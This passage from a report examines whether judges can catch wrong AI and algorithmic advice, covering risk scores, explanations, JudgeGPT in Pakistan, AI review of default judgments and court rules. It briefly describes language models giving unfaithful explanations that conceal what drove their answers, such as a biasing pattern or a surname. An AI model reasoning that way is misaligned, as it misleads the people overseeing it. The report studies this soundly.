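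Fok and Weld support the rule with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the gain without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing how the studies had turned out. The five successes also included mazes and trivia questions, which differ from risk prediction in many ways besides whether an explanation allows verification.

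### What could a judge check?

Nobody can verify at a bail hearing whether a defendant will miss court. Fok and Weld use reoffending as an example of a prediction that depends partly on chance, so even a perfect account of the model's reasoning leaves the answer uncertain. For the same reason, they object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Two loan applicants with identical records may get the same favourable prediction, and one may repay while the other defaults, but a lender who followed the advice both times made the same decision for the same reasons. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person followed the aid when it was likely to do better than she would, given what she could know at the time.

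A judge can still check the facts that went into the prediction, but "Missed hearings: one" doesn't help her much. If the report also gave the date and the case number, Daniel's lawyer could say that he was in hospital that day. The date makes this fact easier to check, just as the highlighted route makes the solution to a maze easier to check. A cited passage might do the same for a text written by AI.

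Even very good checking of facts can correct only some of the wrong predictions. Suppose that one in five wrong recommendations rests on a wrong or missing fact, and that a good explanation lets the judge catch 80 per cent of these. She has no way of telling the other wrong recommendations from right ones, so she rejects them at the same rate, f. Her overall rate of rejecting wrong advice is then

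d = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × f

If she rejects 20 per cent of right advice, d, the share of wrong advice she rejects, is 0.32. With an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, she makes 656 right decisions in 1,000, 44 fewer than if she had always followed the aid. If she rejects only 5 per cent of right advice, d falls to 0.20, but she makes 725 right decisions, 25 more than if she had always followed it. The figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of a real instrument's errors come from bad facts. But the example shows why she would do best to override the aid only when she has found a specific problem, at least when the aid is otherwise more accurate than she is.

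### Making people think before they see the advice

If people don't bother to examine explanations, a system could push them to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person asked for it, another made the person decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer, and the third delayed the suggestion by 30 seconds.

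One study analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. For comparison, some workers had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Made to think first |
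|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without an AI. Thinking first also did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people made to think first chose the right ingredient roughly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the explanation immediately. Both d and f in the formula therefore rose.

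People found a system more complex when it made them think. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong. In those cases, the systems that made people think helped those who enjoy demanding mental work do significantly better at the whole task, including choosing a replacement ingredient. Other people got better at finding the ingredient to replace, but not significantly better at the whole task.

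A court could copy the second method by showing the score only after the judge has entered a tentative decision. The apartment-price experiments give some support for this, but the eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study also decided before they saw an explanation, and then ignored it. Deciding first may protect a judge from bad advice but also make her dismiss good advice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is better than her first view.

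A thirty-second delay would be harder to justify, because it would take up a sixth of a three-minute hearing and the judge might well spend it on the next file instead of thinking about the defendant.

### Feeling that one understands

People often say that explanations help them even when their decisions don't improve. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70 per cent of the people judging beer reviews found the AI useful when it came with explanations written by an expert and adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The group given explanations was not significantly more accurate.

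People's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0 per cent of difficult questions right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also reading its explanation. Their confidence rose over the course of the experiment, but the explanation did not make them more accurate.

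Familiarity with machine learning does not seem to help people notice wrong advice. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning were more confident in their choices and rated the recommendations as more helpful, but they chose the recommended drug less often and scored lower. Because the clinicians reported their own familiarity, some may have been overconfident about machine learning as well as about antidepressants.

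The same doubt applies to studies that measure understanding with a questionnaire. The review of medical imaging praises the methods of an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations got the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but people who gave high ratings may only have felt that they understood the system.

Asking people to predict the system's output is a better test of understanding, but the apartment-price experiments showed that people who pass it may still fail to notice when the system is wrong. Bansal and colleagues also warn that such tests can mislead about how well people will decide with the system's help.

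### How far do these results apply to courts?

Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about food partly because judges and doctors are hard to recruit for experiments. Most participants in the other studies were also online workers doing a short task for a few dollars. Lai and Tan paid five cents a review plus two cents for each correct answer, and Bansal and colleagues' workers spent an average of 13 minutes on the beer and book reviews.

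Experiments with low stakes probably overstate how much people over-rely on advice when they care about the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Judges have much stronger reasons to get a decision right, but they also have less time.

Other features of the experiments made errors easier to catch than they would be in court. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether it was right, so people could learn when the AI tended to fail. Judges seldom get such feedback. The questions in the experiments also had right answers that a careful person could often find. If explanations rarely help people recognize a wrong answer about a beer review, they are unlikely to do better with a prediction about a defendant's future behavior, which a judge can't check when making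 the decision.

The effect of short sessions is harder to guess. With months of practice, judges might learn to use an explanation quickly, or they might stop reading it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test either possibility.

Lack of expertise may matter less than one would expect. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between types of participant, and the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study did no better with explanations than online workers usually do. Neither finding comes from judges, whose expertise lies in weighing evidence and arguments rather than predicting behaviour.

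All of these studies also treat accuracy, or something close to it, as the goal and count every mistake equally. A judge may think it much worse to jail someone who would have returned to court than to release someone who misses a hearing, or the reverse. An explanation that helps her make fewer of the mistakes she considers worse could be an improvement even if her overall accuracy falls.

Explanations can also be useful to people other than the judge. A defendant needs to know which facts produced a score in order to challenge them. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in a model than to improving individual decisions. An auditor of a court's instrument can compare hundreds of explanations and may notice, for instance, that it keeps counting hearings that people missed because they were in hospital. A judge who sees one such case in a three-minute hearing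 has little chance of spotting the pattern.

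## What happens when the aid is a text-writing AI system?

A judge who uses a text-writing AI system has to check a summary, an answer to a legal question or a draft ruling instead of a score. The best evidence on how people manage this comes from a field experiment with judges in Pakistan and a simulation with law students in California. Both suggest that people get more work done with such a system, and the students also made fewer mistakes. But nobody has measured how often judges notice when the system is wrong.

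### Easy to read, slow to check

Suppose the judge in Daniel's case received a half-page summary of his file, written by a language model, instead of his PSA scores. She would understand every sentence, but the summary could still be wrong in several ways:

- It could misstate a fact, for example by saying that Daniel missed two hearings.
- It could cite a ruling that does not exist. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, describe the invention of legal authorities as an error to which chatbots are prone and people are not.
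- It could leave out the letter from the hospital.

The judge can catch a misstated fact or an invented ruling by looking up the source, and a link to the right page makes this quick. An omission is harder to catch, because the links lead only to passages the summary used. To be sure that nothing important is missing, she would have to read the file, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

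The PSA never accounts for why a defendant missed a hearing, so a judge who has learned this can ask about the reason in every case. An AI-written summary, however, may include the reason in one case and omit it in the next.

### What judges want from these systems

It isn't clear how many judges use AI systems in their work. Researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey to a sample of 502 US federal judges, but only 112 (22 per cent) answered. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the replies are a poor guide to how many of the others use it.

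Solovey and her co-authors asked 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, what they would hand over to AI. In three one-hour focus groups, the judges saw many uses for it, such as rewriting a judgment for the public or for a child, but they wanted people to keep making the decisions. One said that law is a matter of practical reasoning and not pure logic, so a judge has to notice when a logical argument is leading to an unjust result. Others thought that people who lose a case accept the result more easily if a person has listened to them.

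The judges also felt they had to check whatever they sign. One said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". Another said that when a human assistant summarizes earlier cases or draws up a chronology, the judge goes back to the cases and the original documents before writing the judgment.

A judge who worked this way would catch most of an AI system's mistakes, including many omissions. But it takes time, and judges saw the least need for AI drafting in the courts that have the most time. Supreme Court judges mostly write their own judgments and want to keep doing so. The focus groups thought AI drafts made more sense in busy lower courts, where judges have less time to write and presumably less time to check.

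Lower courts also have to establish the facts. Judges were happy to let AI set out the facts in an appeal, after a trial judge has settled them. In a trial court, the facts may depend on who is telling the truth, and a county court judge put deciding that "very much on the human side of the boundary". An AI summary of a disputed file could do part of this work without anyone intending it, because writing one means choosing whose version to report first and which details to drop.

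### An experiment with 1,559 judges

Pakistan has tested an AI assistant on a large scale in busy trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes for matching keywords, then sends the question and the ten best-matching passages to the model. Footnotes in the answer link to these passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented citations, but the model can still misread a passage, and the search can miss a relevant ruling.

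The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it, which covered prompts, suitable tasks and the need to check answers against the sources. The second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third received only the general course.

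| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | nearly 60 | about 20 | – |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | more than 200 | fewer than 50 | – |
| Say they often use generative AI | about 68% | about 60% | 55% |

Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT much more. Some of the difference came from the course's five assignments that required AI, but the gap kept widening after the course ended. Over half of the judges without JudgeGPT also said they often used generative AI (last row), presumably commercial chatbots. The experiment therefore compares judges who had a specialized system with judges who had whatever AI tools they could find themselves.

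The course also changed what judges asked for. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts by task. Judges who had taken the targeted course devoted a larger share of their prompts to improving and summarizing text, and a smaller share to open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce false answers. This is encouraging, but a smaller share can still be a larger number. If open questions fell from 30 to 20 per cent of prompts while the total rose from 50 to 200, a judge would ask 40 of them instead of 15. (The percentages are invented.)

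In nearly 60 per cent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the point and wanted help with the wording. In about another fifth, they delegated a substantial piece of judicial work to JudgeGPT, such as assessing which decision was right or writing the reasoning with little guidance.

### Did the courts resolve more cases?

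Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT and the targeted course together raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3 per cent in a typical district. They could not compare individual judges, because Pakistan publishes these figures only by district. Instead, they looked at the first judges to take the targeted course, in March 2024, and calculated what share of each district's judges they made up. They then tested whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024, compared with their own results in the three previous years. The estimate is

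extra cases per year = 9,239 × share of judges in the March 2024 group

In the median district the share was about 20 per cent, which gives 1,848 extra cases. That is a rise of 6.3 per cent on the 29,201 cases the average district resolved a year.

The judges who took the general course started in February 2025, after these court figures end, so the estimate does not come from comparing the three groups in the table. The targeted course increased the use of JudgeGPT, but we don't know whether judges would have resolved fewer cases with JudgeGPT and the general course, or just as many with the targeted course alone.

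The volunteers who went first were chosen at random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random, so districts with many keen judges might have improved anyway. However, the researchers found that districts with larger and smaller shares of volunteers were similar beforehand and that their results had not been diverging.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimate is too high, or that JudgeGPT was not the only cause. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's total by 6.3 per cent, each of them must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases. For the average participant, who reported deciding 115 cases a month, that is roughly 36 more. But judges who took the targeted course sent only about five prompts a week, or 22 a month. Each prompt would have had to lead to more than one extra resolved case, which seems unlikely.

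The course may have changed the judges' work in other ways, or encouraged them to use commercial chatbots as well. Longer hours are a less likely explanation, since the judges did not report spending more time on research or administration.

### What the appeals do not show

Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals to other judges within the district courts to find out whether faster work meant worse decisions. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure, the estimated drop was less than 0.2 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. This is reasonable evidence that people did not challenge many more decisions.

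The appeal rate is much weaker evidence that the decisions contained no false statements from JudgeGPT. A party who notices an invented precedent may appeal because of it, but any number of unnoticed errors would leave the rate unchanged. Some people also can't afford to appeal. The High Courts' decisions to overturn rulings would be more informative, but the researchers expect to wait several years for enough of them.

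The researchers also examined rulings that judges had submitted for their courses. They had a language model compare rulings by the same judge from before and after the course, without labels showing which came first. The model rated the later ruling higher in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the targeted course, compared with 42 per cent for those without JudgeGPT. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample of the same pairs, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's.

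This comparison covered only 259 judges, who had chosen which rulings to submit, and one of the statistical tests could not rule out chance. The measure also rewards clarity, a good account of the facts and sound legal reasoning. A reader who does not look up the precedents may give high marks for all three to a ruling that cites an invented one. Another of the researchers' measures counts references to statutes and precedents, whether or not they are real.

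None of these results shows whether judges caught JudgeGPT's false answers. Mehmood and colleagues already have much of the material needed to find out, since they kept the chats and collected about 4,000 rulings. Lawyers could check a sample of the answers and search the same judges' later rulings for the false ones. A future version of the software could also record how often judges open the footnotes.

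### Law students with cited passages

A study in California does report what people did when the AI system was wrong, though its participants were law students. It concerned default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued does not respond. In debt cases in Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people who check a debt collector's claim. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

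In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four per cent had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as the collector having sued too late. The 188 included a random sample of 92 cases in which a collector had requested judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests, although six of the cases had such defects.

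The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement in steps:

1. The software finds the four or ten pages most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model picks out the quotations and tables that it needs.
3. The software looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
4. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with links to the pages.

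The third step prevents invented quotations, but the model can still overlook a relevant page or draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine passage.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes per case. Half of the students had the assistant, and they were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it. (The 5.6 per cent in Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, appears to come from an earlier version of the same study.) Because students were already right most of the time, the gain in accuracy cut the share of wrong answers by almost half, from about 12 to 6 per cent.

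The published rates allow a rough estimate of what kinds of mistakes the assistant prevented. Each group made 1,428 decisions about whether a case met a single requirement, and in 89 of them the case did not meet it.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 89) | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | 143 | 76 |

Students with the assistant avoided about 75 mistakes, of which 67 were false alarms and only eight were missed defects. Most of the improvement would therefore have helped debt collectors with valid claims. Of the 11 cases with a major defect, students with the assistant rejected nine, compared with eight for the other students. The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem, since it hardly ever rejects a request. Its staff might find many more defects, or they might get used to dismissing the assistant's warnings.

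### When the assistant was wrong

The assistant's recommendation was wrong in about 104 of the 1,428 decisions. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these errors but followed the wrong advice in some decisions that students without the assistant tended to get right. Students did slightly worse with wrong advice than with no advice, as in other studies of over-reliance, but these losses were smaller than the gains from good advice.

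We estimate that the students rejected bad advice at about 15 times the rate at which they rejected good advice. They made 90 mistakes in total. If they caught just over half of the 104 errors in the advice, they followed about 50 and rejected about 40 of the good recommendations (3 per cent). If they caught every error, they rejected 90 of the good recommendations (7 per cent). The ratio is about the same in both cases. The online workers who judged hotel reviews with Lai and Tan's heatmaps rejected bad advice only slightly more often than good advice.

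The cited passages are a plausible reason, because they made the advice easy to check. But the study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it cannot separate the effect of the passages from that of the task. The task may have mattered because a date of last payment is either in the file or not, and the students got 88 per cent of the answers right on their own. A judge deciding whether a precedent applies to unusual facts would have no passage that settles the question.

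The students also used the assistant for only one session. Court staff who used it for months and saw that 93 per cent of its recommendations were right might open the links less often. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the Los Angeles court, which could test this.

### Do written reasons show how the system got its answer?

The sentences in the assistant's explanations deserve less trust than the links. For the PSA, a list of the most influential factors follows from the calculation. A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by generating text that fits what came before, so the reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.

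Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), which showed that such explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what led to the answer. In one test, the researchers gave language models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then answered "A" more often on new questions, but their explanations gave plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The experiment used models from 2023, so it doesn't show how often current systems do this.

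A judge can sometimes use the reasons an AI system gives even if they don't reflect how it produced its answer. If a draft ruling gives a sound legal argument and the judge has checked it against the law and the file, she can adopt the argument as her own, as she might adopt one from a lawyer who was paid to make it.

They matter more if she reads the reasons to check whether something improper influenced the system. Suppose a model recommends stricter conditions for Daniel partly because of his surname. It could still write that he has an open case and recently missed court. Both facts are true and are good reasons, so the judge would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

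Someone can detect such an influence only by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes. Worledge and colleagues did this by replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest a different race or gender. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the groups. A court can run this kind of test before it adopts a system, but a judge can't run it during a hearing.

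### Highlighting and summaries

Other ways of helping people read legal documents have had mixed results. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked them to find details in each and assess the plaintiff's case. Some students also saw a one-sentence summary written by an AI model, some saw blue shading over the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary, and some saw both.

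Highlighting reduced the time students needed by 30 per cent, with no loss of quality on any of the researchers' measures. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

The summaries may not have helped because they left out details the students needed. One covered only the claim that the defendant had wrongly tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information. A student who had to find the state in which the company receives legal documents still needed to search the complaint. Highlighting keeps the original text in front of readers, so if they doubt the choice of highlights, they can read the lines around them. In a parallel study with the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not draw attention away from the rest of the document.

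These results do not show what happens when the AI makes mistakes. The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had both judged good enough to publish. In a random sample of 100, 58 summaries met that standard. A judge who uses such a system every day would also see summaries like the other 42.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same AI model, in which Norkute and colleagues (2021) timed two legally trained reviewers whose job was to check its summaries at the company that uses it. Highlighting the words that had most influenced a summary cut the average review from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlighting the words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary did not save time.

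The reviewers also said that the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. This could be good, if they found the relevant passages faster, or bad, if they checked less. Norkute and colleagues required the reviewers' work to be of acceptable quality but did not score it, so the study cannot show which happened.

### Rulings that judges had to withdraw

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI systems. Both wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, to explain. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft an order. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Both judges said their courts had issued the drafts before the usual review.

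These failures differ from the ones that the experiments measure. The law students looked at the assistant's recommendations and missed some of the errors, whereas in Mississippi and New Jersey, by the judges' own accounts, the normal checks had not taken place. Better citations would not have helped if nobody followed them. A clerk and an intern had used the AI systems, and a judge who does not know that a draft contains AI-written text has no reason to look for invented quotations.

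Known cases like these cannot tell us how often AI errors get into rulings. Suppose judges issue N rulings with the help of AI, a share e of them contain a serious AI error, and the public learns of a share c of those errors. The number of known cases is then

K = N × e × c

Only K, the number of errors that have come to light, is known. If judges had prepared 10,000 rulings with AI and every error came to light, two known cases would mean an error rate of 0.02 per cent. If only one error in 100 came to light, the rate would be 2 per cent. Nobody knows how many rulings judges have prepared with AI, so this range is only an illustration.

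Errors are also more likely to be noticed in some courts than in others. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes in both withdrawn rulings. The losing side's lawyers have good reason to look up the authorities a judge relied on. In a Los Angeles debt case, the defendant has usually not responded, and the collector has no reason to complain about a ruling in its favour. An AI error there could cost someone part of their wages without anyone discovering it.

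## Would the safeguards in law and court rules work?

Most rules on algorithmic advice in court tell judges to learn a tool's limits, watch for its errors and make the final decision themselves. There is little evidence that judges who follow these rules will notice when the advice is wrong. Safeguards look more promising when they give someone a fact to check or let a court measure how its judges respond to bad advice.

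### Wisconsin's warnings

The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had ruled out probation for Loomis because of the seriousness of his crime, his history on supervision and his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the company that sold COMPAS kept the calculation secret.

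The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

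- the company does not disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors
- the scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

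The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But a judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether it did so for the man in front of her, or by how much. A local figure, such as the percentage of people with his score who offended again, would help her more.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief in which the company that developed COMPAS offered to discuss it. The court then expected trial judges, who have far less time for each case, to work out how much weight the scores deserved.

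Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Considering a score is hard to distinguish from relying on it. The trial judge later explained that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which had only reinforced the other reasons, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but the English magistrates in Dhami's study often misjudged which facts drove their decisions. It is also doubtful that COMPAS reinforced the other reasons, because it draws largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so a high score partly repeats the same evidence.

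The ruling is more convincing about facts. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and the court pointed out that he could check them. He could notice a wrong answer without understanding the calculation.

### Do warnings change decisions?

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. They decided whether to grant bail in 50 past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

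The researchers then tried to strengthen the warnings. Plainer language made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. Only a combination of striking graphics, feedback and payment for correct answers clearly made people follow the advice less. But this did more harm than good, because they mostly rejected advice that was closer to the truth.

The participants were laypeople deciding about bail, whereas the Wisconsin warnings are for judges at sentencing. A judge might take a warning from her state's supreme court more seriously, but she will see the same paragraph in every report and probably stop reading it.

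Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report the more encouraging result that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI system's bias. Resisting a bias that runs through a system's advice differs from spotting which single recommendation is wrong. A warning might help with the first because the person only has to adjust their judgment in the opposite direction.

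Training has worked slightly better than warnings. It changed what Pakistani judges asked an AI system to do and reduced one of the two kinds of error among the students in Skitka's study, but it did not get the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study to use explanations.

### What European law expects of a judge

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

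The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case. Legal scholars disagree about how much this covers, for instance whether it includes tools that search for precedents. It is also unclear whether a simple points table like the PSA counts as an AI system.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems on this list, they now start on 2 December 2027.

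A supplier can support comprehension with a good manual, and action with a button that lets the judge reject the output. Article 14 does much less to support evaluation. It requires that people be able to watch for malfunctions, but it does not set a share of wrong recommendations that they must catch. A tool could apparently satisfy it even if the judges who used it caught one error in ten. Judges also need more than an awareness of automation bias to identify which of the day's 20 recommendations to recheck.

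Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act doesn't specify whether this includes how the system works. In February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that an explanation given under a similar right in data protection law must be understandable to laypeople, and that it could show how far different data would have changed the result.

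That is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that eight US judges ignored. But these rights give it to the defendant, who may have more use for it. If Daniel's lawyer learns that the recommendation would have been one level lower without the missed hearing, he has a reason to ask about the hearing and bring the letter from the hospital. The judge then hears about Daniel rather than the model, and she knows how to weigh facts about a defendant.

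### What courts ask of their own judges

The National Center for State Courts, which supports US state courts, sorts uses of AI by risk. R Street Institute summarizes the scheme in an article on AI in the courts:

| Risk | Examples | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarizing meetings | Supervise |
| Moderate | Legal research, drafting opinions | Actively verify accuracy |
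| High | Pretrial risk assessment, sentencing recommendations | Review the output and make the final decision |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about incarceration, family relations or health | Not use AI |

Under the scheme, judges are asked to verify drafts, which they can check against the sources, but only to review risk scores, whose predictions they can't check. A judge can make every final decision herself and still follow most of the bad advice. The center could at least ask someone to verify the facts behind a score.

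Quebec's courts are much stricter about drafting. On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of the province's four levels of court signed common guidelines (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*). The guidelines cover only generative AI, such as chatbots, not risk scores. They advise judges not to use it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, or writing the reasons for a decision. Judges may consider it for some secondary tasks, including correcting the language of texts other than draft judgments, putting facts they have already identified in chronological order, and producing a strictly descriptive summary of a document.

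Under the guidelines, judges need not be technical experts, but they should be able to recognize invented content, bias, factual errors and anchoring. They should also check all AI-generated content against the source, whether that is their own notes, a recording or the original decision. The courts acknowledge that this checking may cancel out the time saved.

A rule like this is demanding, but it fits the evidence, because judges can check a text against its source. It also addresses a kind of error that has already caused trouble in Québec. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which an arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist, which anyone who looked them up would have discovered.

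The distinction between describing and judging is a weaker safeguard. The guidelines allow an AI system to report what someone said or wrote, but only the judge may decide what is relevant. Yet if a system leaves the hospital letter out of a purely descriptive summary of Daniel's file, it in effect treats the letter as irrelevant.

The guidelines are recommendations, so their effect depends on whether judges follow them when unsupervised. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several judges were already using such tools in 2024 without any oversight by the court. The court then ran a pilot with 22 volunteer judges, about 11 per cent of its bench, according to its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Judges under pressure may well skip some of the checking to keep the time that the tools save them.

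### Should courts demand explanations or simpler models?

Ashley Deeks, a US law professor, argued in 2019 that judges should demand explanations of the algorithms that come before them. She thinks courts can work out case by case what a good explanation is in criminal, administrative and civil law, as they have developed much of the common law. Developers would then have a reason to build explanations that suit those settings.

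Her proposal works best when the case is about the algorithm itself, because the parties then have months instead of minutes and can call experts. *Loomis* supports her view that judges should insist on answers, since the court ruled on COMPAS without getting them. But courts can improve their demands only if they find out which explanations help, and an appeal rarely reveals this. It shows whether lawyers argued about an explanation, but not whether the explanation helped a judge notice a bad score. The Pennsylvania study of risk reports showed that practitioners' preferences are not a reliable guide either.

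Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that criminal courts should use interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of black boxes, unless the government can justify doing otherwise. They dispute the common belief that secrecy or complexity makes models more accurate. COMPAS supports their view, because it is only modestly accurate and resembles a simple weighted sum.

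In the apartment-price experiments, seeing how a simple model worked did not help people catch its worst error, but Garrett and Rudin's case is stronger if someone other than the judge checks the model. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. With a published formula, either side's expert could have settled this quickly. Defence lawyers could also recompute their clients' scores and researchers could test the formula on local data, and judges would benefit from these checks without having to study the formula themselves.

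The same rule would be hard to apply to AI systems that write text, since none in common use is interpretable. Courts would have to give up these systems or justify an exception, and the best justification would probably be that people can check the text against its sources.

### When oversight gives approval without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make governments feel safe in adopting flawed tools, and shift the blame for errors to the officials who were supposed to catch them.

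Some safeguards in European law can stop applying once a person is involved. The right to an explanation in data protection law covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a judge's involvement normally removes it. Regulators require the involvement to be more than a formality, but a defendant will find it hard to prove that a judge's review was only a formality. The AI Act requires people to disclose that AI wrote certain texts on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is unclear whether checking the spelling would count as a review.

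Green's description does not fit every case. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and the law students who reviewed default judgments resisted much of the bad advice they received. They had time and a separate source to check. It would help a court to know whether its own judges have the same.

Green's remedy fits this evidence better than his diagnosis does. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show, before they adopt it, that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review their evidence. A bail court, for example, would have to test how often its judges catch errors at the speed of an ordinary hearing. If they rarely do, the court could change the hearings, have a clerk check the facts or decide against the tool.

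### Who should have to give reasons?

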